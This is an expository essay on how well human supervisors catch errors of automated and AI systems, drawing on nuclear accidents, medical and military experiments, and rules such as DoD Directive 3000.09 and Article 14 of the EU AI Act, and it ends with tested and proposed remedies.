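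The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began with a minor fault in the water supply to the steam generators. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the crew believed it was shut. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water.

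A few minutes later the crew sharply reduced the flow from those pumps. A gauge showed that the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, was filling up, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. They took the high reading to mean that the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through the valve. About half of the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the crew had left the emergency pumps running.

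The crew at Three Mile Island failed to catch the stuck valve, which the misleading light made hard to notice. They also cut the emergency flow, a false override for which their training deserves a large share of the blame. In 1977 a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had reduced the emergency flow for the same reason after a similar valve stuck open, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island it took more than two hours, and a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a second valve behind the stuck one. This supports giving some credit to fresh observers, though a better indicator might have helped sooner. In the Norwegian simulator, every crew whose display correctly showed a leaking relief valve as open ordered the valve behind it closed within five minutes.

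Suppose that an automatic cooling system fails to start on one demand in a hundred and operators start it by hand in 90% of those cases. By the break-even rule, they would cancel that benefit if they wrongly shut the system down on 0.9% of the occasions when it worked. An analyst who counts only the successful manual starts can't tell whether the operators make the plant safer. Conventional risk assessments have mostly left out mistaken shutdowns of this kind, because there are countless unneeded actions an operator could take.

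The simulator data are somewhat reassuring. Kim and colleagues recorded only 12 unguided actions in 223 sessions, and the crews corrected seven of them. Park and colleagues list none in the 165 sessions from digital control rooms. Preventing operators from stopping the pumps would not be a good solution, because when a steam generator tube bursts, the crew has to stop the emergency injection at the right moment. No crew in the Norwegian study failed to do so.

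Davis-Besse had another emergency on 9 June 1985, when it lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. An operator tried to start the backup supply before the automatic system did, but pressed the wrong pair of buttons and shut off the backup water instead. The crew soon noticed the mistake, but by then both backup pumps had stopped because their turbines had run too fast, and the valves would not reopen from the control room. Operators went to the equipment, opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps. The steam generators had been without water for about 12 minutes, and the core was undamaged.

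In this case, the same crew introduced an error and then recovered from it, along with several equipment failures that they may not have caused. The crew also held off on the direct emergency cooling that their procedure called for, which would have released radioactive water inside the containment building. They expected to restore the normal supply soon, and they did. Because they departed from the procedure but achieved a good outcome, a risk analyst and an accident investigator could reasonably score them differently.

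At Fukushima Daini in Japan, operators had to repair damage that no automatic system could deal with. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled most of the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the plant's four reactors. The reactors had shut down automatically, but three had lost their normal means of removing the remaining heat. Staff kept water flowing into the reactors while they brought in replacement motors, and about 200 people laid some nine kilometres of heavy power cable, largely by hand, in roughly a day. The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, had put one reactor first, but he changed the order of the work when pressure began to rise faster in another. All four reactors were safely cold by 15 March.

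The workers had a great advantage over their colleagues at the nearby Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down, because an outside power line had survived at Daini. Their control rooms therefore still had working instruments, and the new cables had a source of power. The comparison doesn't show that the Daini staff were more skilful, but the surviving line would not have been enough without their work.

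An analyst before 2011 would have found it very hard to credit this recovery, because no procedure described it, nobody had practised it, and no simulator reproduces laying cable across a flooded site. Xing and colleagues designed the NRC's newer method to cover the portable pumps and generators that American plants can now connect in an emergency. Crews can practise with that equipment, so analysts can time them and count their mistakes, but analysts have no such count for changing the plan halfway through, as Masuda did.

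## Trials and field records of people overseeing AI

Nuclear analysts have few counts of people correcting a machine. Such counts are easier to collect for AI, because researchers can give a model questions whose answers they know and watch how people handle its mistakes. Records of people overseeing AI in ordinary work are much rarer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines software developers who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. It describes most earlier research on oversight as either controlled tests of artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual work.

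### Teams compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from earlier experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to a summary of these results in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, the pairs did worse on decisions but better when creating content. They outperformed both the person and the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

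Newer evidence suggests that the overall loss has not faded, although it disappeared when the 2024 team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pair would score at about the 36th percentile of the better one's performances.

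The 95% confidence interval for the larger loss runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the earlier figure, so the difference doesn't show that teamwork is getting worse. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked the automated process on only 30 papers at each stage.

For someone deciding whether to add a supervisor, the better of the person alone and the AI alone can be too strict a standard. A person supervising a weak AI might improve on its results and still do worse than a person working alone. On decision tasks, however, the AI usually did better than the person, so the comparison was mostly with the AI alone, as in the break-even rule.

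Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. Feedback may also help, by showing people which of their overrides were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result and found that most had neglected ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them how their decisions had turned out. The studies that did help participants learn had better results, but this evidence is tentative.

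### Doctors who could correct an AI's diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI. The others saw uncorrected answers from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats.

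| What the radiologists saw | AI right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A diagnosis alone** | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| **Five possible diagnoses, most likely first** | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| **A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct.)

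Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses and only 6–9% of its right ones. The AI alone still did better than every group of radiologists. Those who saw the reasoning would easily have outperformed the AI if they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the correct one. Their lower accuracy implies that they reached the correct diagnosis in fewer than about 37% of the cases the AI got wrong, so they often rejected a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one.

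The reasoning still raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group, while the list of five gave no clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors treated the list as complete and stopped considering other diagnoses. The AI was right more often in some formats than in others, which makes the formats harder to compare. Reasoning kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they included only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The 30% figure comes from only four wrong answers, each seen by 23 radiologists.

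The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with less encouraging results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

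Another trial tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In 2025, each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received recommendations without errors and chose the right main diagnosis 90.5% of the time. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their accuracy was 76.1%. If this second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its accuracy on the other three was about 62%.

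These doctors seem to have resisted wrong advice much better than the radiologists, but some never saw it because consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The rest couldn't be misled by its errors, but they also missed its correct advice.

The estimates below express the results of the three experiments in terms of the break-even rule. A wrong output counts as fixed only if the person reached the right answer.

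| Group | Wrong outputs fixed (*d*) | Right outputs spoiled (*f*) | Errors per 100, AI alone | Errors per 100, AI and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms, least experienced** | 20% | 20% | 30 | 38 |
| **Mammograms, most experienced** | 46% | 18% | 30 | 29 |
| **Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning** | Under 37% | 6–9% | 20 | More than 20 |
| **Doctors in Pakistan, planted errors** | About 62% | About 10% | 50 | 24 |

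The doctors in Pakistan look best partly because the researchers had deliberately put errors in half of the AI's answers. If they caught and introduced errors at the same rates elsewhere, they would improve only on an AI that was wrong more than about 13% of the time. When the AI's recommendations were all correct, the doctors introduced errors into almost 10% of them.

Wrong advice may do less damage when people commit to an answer before they see it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images before receiving the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By those figures, the feedback would help on average if it were right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, so their threshold is about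 42%. Both thresholds are far below the 83% accuracy that advice about ice needed to help pilots.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion can protect them from bad suggestions, but it may also make good ones less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if the doctors saw them early, but had minimal benefit once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

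### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

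After receiving advice from an AI, people with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than that conclusion suggests, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little evidence about people who know a lot about it.

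A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered easier rounds, in which the aircraft's features were visible. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the matched public sample. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, a difference the public sample did not respond to.

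Training may explain some of this, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap. They could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which AI tools became much more familiar.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a very high value of *f*. That figure almost certainly includes rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI and kept a correct answer. The public sample completed 7,020 rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice and half of them easy, which makes about 1,580 easy rounds with advice. The results table counts 1,592, so it seems to include all of them, whether or not the person first disagreed with the AI. The true rate must be lower, but the published totals aren't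 enough to calculate it.

Kahn and colleagues also use the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, and state that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official inquiry doesn't support this, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types.

### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

Bainbridge predicted that people overseeing a machine would lose the skill they need to catch its errors. An hour-long experiment is too short to test this. Colonoscopy offers a better test, because hospitals have introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors there still perform some examinations without it.

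*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study from Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Before clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when the same clinics performed examinations without AI, the rate was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so it can't establish that exposure to AI caused the fall. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of it.

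A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
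|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. But their performance afterwards was no better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

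The Norwegian results are evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, though a smaller loss remains possible. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, which is below the 95% confidence interval for Norway's experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12). The two studies also measured different things, and the Norwegian doctors had used AI in relatively few examinations, averaging about 90 each in the inexperienced group and 180 in the experienced one. The experienced doctors may never have come to depend on the AI, since it did not improve their results.

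If doctors did lose skill, the loss would matter when the AI was unavailable or missed a growth that the doctor would once have found, but it would not mean that the AI had harmed patients overall.

### What people caught in ordinary use

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) documents experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents that chose measurements, analysed the data and wrote up the results. The coordinating agent introduced the most errors and corrected many of them itself. Of the errors not caught by whoever made them, the person often caught about as many as the coordinating agent did.

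The person noticed, for example, that the measurements had drifted towards one kind of structure in the sample and away from another, and that the agents had fitted curves to data with no valid peaks. In another case, the measuring positions were 0.05 millimetres apart although the settings allowed steps of 0.01, which led an agent to find and fix a fault in the code. The agents also corrected the person, who had given them the wrong data folder, entered a value that was off by a factor of ten, and said that no data existed when the files were already on the disk.

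The person and the agents did well partly because they looked at different evidence. The agents often worked from code and logs, while the person looked at graphs and asked whether the results made physical sense. A detection rate can't be calculated from the record, because it contains only errors that somebody eventually caught.

Partly automated cars provide a much larger field record, mostly of failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Shortly before the crash, Tesla's president had tested the system and written that he became so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while dealing with emails and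 calls.

American regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. They concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In crashes that would also have happened with nobody at the wheel, the inattentive driver failed to catch the system's error. Like accident records in aviation, the crash files don't show how often drivers took over in time.

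### Persuasive answers and nothing to check them against

Older automation usually gave its operators a number, a label or an alarm. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and they may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Evidence on explanations in general is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Yet radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected most of its wrong diagnoses. Reasoning probably helps readers who know enough to find the faulty step and is more likely to mislead those who don't.

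According to the same review, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Skitka's students had gauges to check against, and the nuclear warning officers of 1979 and 1980 had independent sensors. Someone who wants to check an AI's summary of a long document may have no way to do so except by reading the document.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* suggests that unaided laypeople can add little to an AI model's accuracy. The study tested a small 2025 model and volunteers recruited online on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. On the main test questions, the model answered 68.9% correctly, while a majority vote of the volunteers was right on 49.9%. The volunteers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model was wrong on 31.1%, so even a perfect system for deciding when to trust the volunteers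 could have corrected at most 29% of its errors.

No such system was available. The researchers tried using the volunteers' answers when the model's confidence was low, but this improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, because the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. The volunteers did better than the model on only one of the eight sets of questions, the one about deception, and there they led by one question in 60. Experts would presumably improve accuracy more than the volunteers did.

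On the questions the model was least confident about, the researchers also showed volunteers its two best answers, each with a short explanation. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points when they were wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The volunteers improved mainly by adopting good answers, so the help did little for the most important task in oversight, catching the model's errors.

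One possible remedy is to show people how far they can trust the AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

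Like a second sensor, the traffic light protects doctors only from errors that the rating models don't share. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three rating models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. But all three could share mistakes that arise naturally. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own work, where one model audited the output of others.

### Volume, speed and military targeting

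Software that helps armed forces choose targets adds to these problems by increasing the number of targets and the speed at which they are chosen. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to combine sensor data and identify targets. With it, 20 people in one army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, US commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

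These figures measure staffing and speed, and don't show whether reviewers were catching mistakes. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target receives about a hundredth of the human labour. That may be harmless if the software replaced only clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, but it is dangerous if the software also replaced some of the work of comparing sources and noticing errors. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know how often the software proposed wrong targets and how often reviewers rejected them.

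The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports claimed operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues say this is probably incorrect, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation. They say the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

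If they are right, a longer review might not have prevented many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that commanders accept identifications that are 90% likely to be correct. A reviewer who applies that rule perfectly, with no further evidence, will still approve one wrong target in ten. Each would count as an error the reviewer missed, though the commanders who set the threshold would bear much of the responsibility. The competing accounts do not settle the usual review time or the actual error rate.

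## What rules ask of human supervisors and what would make supervision work

When commanders decide how certain an identification must be, they also decide how much a human reviewer can add. Published rules on human oversight mostly do not address that decision. They call for a trained person who can step in, on the assumption that this person will recognise when to intervene.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

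The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot, because the directive permits autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service.

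The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the omission when the department revised the 2012 text. The revision kept the wording, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Because the word is vague, one policy can cover both weapons that act in seconds and weapons that act in hours, but nobody can measure whether a weapon complies.

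Other parts are more concrete. Displays must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and must give clear feedback on the system's status. Such a display could have helped the officer whose order led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F/A-18. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or prompt the operator for input.

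The senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description. The exemption therefore covers the engagements in which a supervisor has the least time. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, although a statute reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notification of such waivers.

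The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This assumes that a person can notice an error, understand it and act before the missile arrives. The crew that shot down the RAF Tornado had about a minute to do this, and no evidence that the classification was wrong.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. The department does not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision restricted operators' judgement over the use of force.

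Congress may also act. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) appeared in July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) still described the measure as a bill on 17 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the elections.

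Practice can lag behind written rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it can't show how common this is. But without monitoring, the Pentagon will have no way to learn how often operators catch a system's errors or spoil its correct outputs.

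### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes hiring and credit-scoring systems and many medical devices. It does not apply to military systems. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

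The article names automation bias and says systems must reach users in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Awareness gives only partial protection. Training about automation bias led Skitka's students to follow fewer wrong instructions but not to notice more silent failures, and a "Verify" prompt beside each instruction did not help. Planted errors lowered the accuracy of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training.

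For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This assumes that the second person's judgement is independent of the first's.

These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

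### Human control of nuclear weapons

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither statement is a treaty or sets up inspections.

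The two statements cover different people. Petrov's job was to inform those who might decide to use weapons, so the American wording would protect a job like his, but the wording agreed with China would not. Under that joint statement, a leader who ordered a launch based on a fully automatic warning would still have kept human control over the decision. The joint statement relies on a leader being able to judge a warning in a few minutes, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended because officers lower in the chain of command checked the warnings against other sensors.

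The American commitment also has one fewer document supporting it. Guidance issued under Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to take people out of these steps, but a White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The policy itself probably didn't change, because Congress had separately declared that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

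### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, in the Ukrainian outlet Главком, relays a Washington Post account of the session in early September 2026. According to three people familiar with the closed meetings, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day getting provisions removed from the draft. One would have required a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, and others would have required such systems to behave predictably and reliably. Delegations were due to meet again in November to decide whether the talks should lead to a formal mandate or treaty.

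The deleted check relied on reviewers being able to tell a wrong target from a right one, and its value would have depended on what evidence they had besides the AI's. The deleted reliability requirement would have applied to the machine, so it might have protected civilians even where reviewers could add little.

### Context, restraint and accountability

Defenders of human control argue that a person notices things the designers left out. The captain of USS Sides judged the Iranian airliner harmless partly from experience of the region, which was not in any sensor reading. People may also hesitate before killing in a way that software does not, and a court can try a person if something goes wrong. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the laws of war, which require attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

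A rule that places someone at a console doesn't by itself create the conditions that all three benefits depend on. A reviewer who has only seconds and sees only the machine's output has no context to add. Hesitation helps if the machine is wrong, but it can get people killed if the machine is right. Accountability doesn't require a veto, because a court could hold the commander responsible for choosing to switch the weapon on. This last point is the hardest for defenders of the veto to answer, although a commander who decides hours in advance knows less about who will be in the target area.

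### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies also do harm by letting agencies defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

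The best reply to Green is that a flawed algorithm with a weak supervisor may still do better than the unaided officials it replaces. In Lyell's study, medical students missed far fewer dangerous drugs with correct alerts than with no alerts. The AI Act also requires providers to test their systems and manage their risks, so human oversight isn't the only safeguard. But if the benefit comes from the algorithm and the testing, much of Green's argument still holds. His demand for evidence is also practical, because an agency could plant known errors in a trial and measure *d* and *f* before promising that a human would catch mistakes.

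### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, even when they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft.

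Her own examples also show the limits of the idea. The Three Mile Island crew did much of the damage by turning down emergency pumps that were working. Telling operators that they are never at fault may also remove an incentive to be careful. A fair judgment depends on what evidence and training the operator had. By that standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly have done better, but the adviser on the Vincennes could have checked the altitude in front of him.

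The White House memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI "at every level of command". This places some responsibility on people above the operator, which partly addresses Elish's concern, but the memorandum does not cover the contractor who designed the display.

### Removing the veto

Some military planners think waiting for a person to act will lose battles. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be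 true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

The argument that human approval takes too long is sound for some engagements. Suppose a ship's defences propose 1,000 shots during a missile attack and ten are wrong. Operators who must approve each shot stop five of those ten, but the delay lets 99 of the 990 real missiles through. Requiring approval would be worthwhile only if a wrong shot did at least about 20 times as much harm as a missed missile.

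Suppose the same ship is patrolling a busy airway in peacetime, and 900 of the 1,000 proposed targets are harmless. Operators with the same skill and delay would prevent 450 wrong shots and let ten missiles through. These numbers are invented, but they show that a navy might reasonably drop the veto in one setting and insist on it in the other. The doctrine concerns targeting in general, including targets that planners can study for hours, and speed is a poor reason to remove a person from those decisions.

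Supervision takes less time when operators can only interrupt the machine than when they must approve its actions, but they then have to notice when something is wrong. People in the experiments were worst at this when the machine usually worked and they had other things to do.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Independent information* has the best support. It helped both Wickens's air traffic volunteers and the nuclear warning officers of 1979 and 1980. The directive and Article 14 both require operators to be able to understand the system, but neither requires that they have independent information. Understanding helps less if the operator and the machine rely on the same faulty sensor.

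More time helps if people use it to think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some interfaces made people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less, so a hospital or army should expect staff to switch such a feature off if they can. Extra time doesn't help people who have no doubts, like the officers of the Royal Majesty.

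*Planted failures* are meant to keep people looking for problems they rarely find. In an experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The same group later showed that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, restored much of the lost detection. These bursts probably also cause more false alarms, because people become more willing to report a target.

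Airports apply the same idea by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Managers can then measure each screener's detection rate, which is rarely known for other human supervisors. It is harder to establish whether the practice makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because nobody knows how many real ones get through.

Seeing automation fail during training has a similar effect on the people who supervise it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 volunteers run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Planting failures in a live warning system is riskier, since a test set off the false alarm of 1979 and a drill set off the one in 2018.

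*Practice at manual control* improved monitoring in the laboratory when the system handed the task back from time to time. Evidence from working pilots is less clear. Casner's pilots kept most of their manual skill without much practice. But when Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, those with more recent practice flew it more accurately. Those pilots also flew short routes and differed from the others in other ways. Both studies tested flying skill, not whether pilots notice that the automation has failed.

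*A second reviewer* helps if the two work independently. Adding a partner did not help Skitka's students. But Taylor and Potts (2008), who pooled studies of breast screening, found that a second reader, with a third opinion where the two disagreed, raised the odds of detecting a cancer by about 8% and lowered the odds of recalling a woman for more tests by about 6%. Most remedies that catch more errors also produce more false alarms, but this one produced fewer.

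A hospital can also reserve the second reader for difficult cases. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to score each mammogram for one group. One radiologist then judged most of these mammograms, and two judged the riskiest. This approach detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and radiologists did 44% less reading.

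### Remedies that remain mostly proposals

A *safe default* means that a machine stops or requests human input when its confidence is low. The directive requires this of a weapon that can't keep within its intended limits. The closest test comes from medicine, where Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) used past British mammograms to train software to choose between relying on the AI and relying on a doctor. The software would have cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, but this was a calculation on old records, not a trial with doctors at work.

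The method also fails when the machine is confidently wrong, as the model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* often was. Some systems also have no safe default. Not launching is the safer response to a doubtful nuclear warning, but a Patriot crew that holds fire may die if the missile is real.

*Limits on where a system may act* would cap the damage from an error that nobody catches, and they don't depend on anyone staying alert. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed restricting autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and situation. The directive already requires engagements to fit a time and area that match the commander's intentions, but it lets the commander choose both. The F-16's ground-collision system has a similar limit, since it may take control only at the last moment.

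No experiment has compared the same weapon with and without such limits. People can also undo a limit by mistake, as an officer did by ordering the Patriot launchers to ready status.
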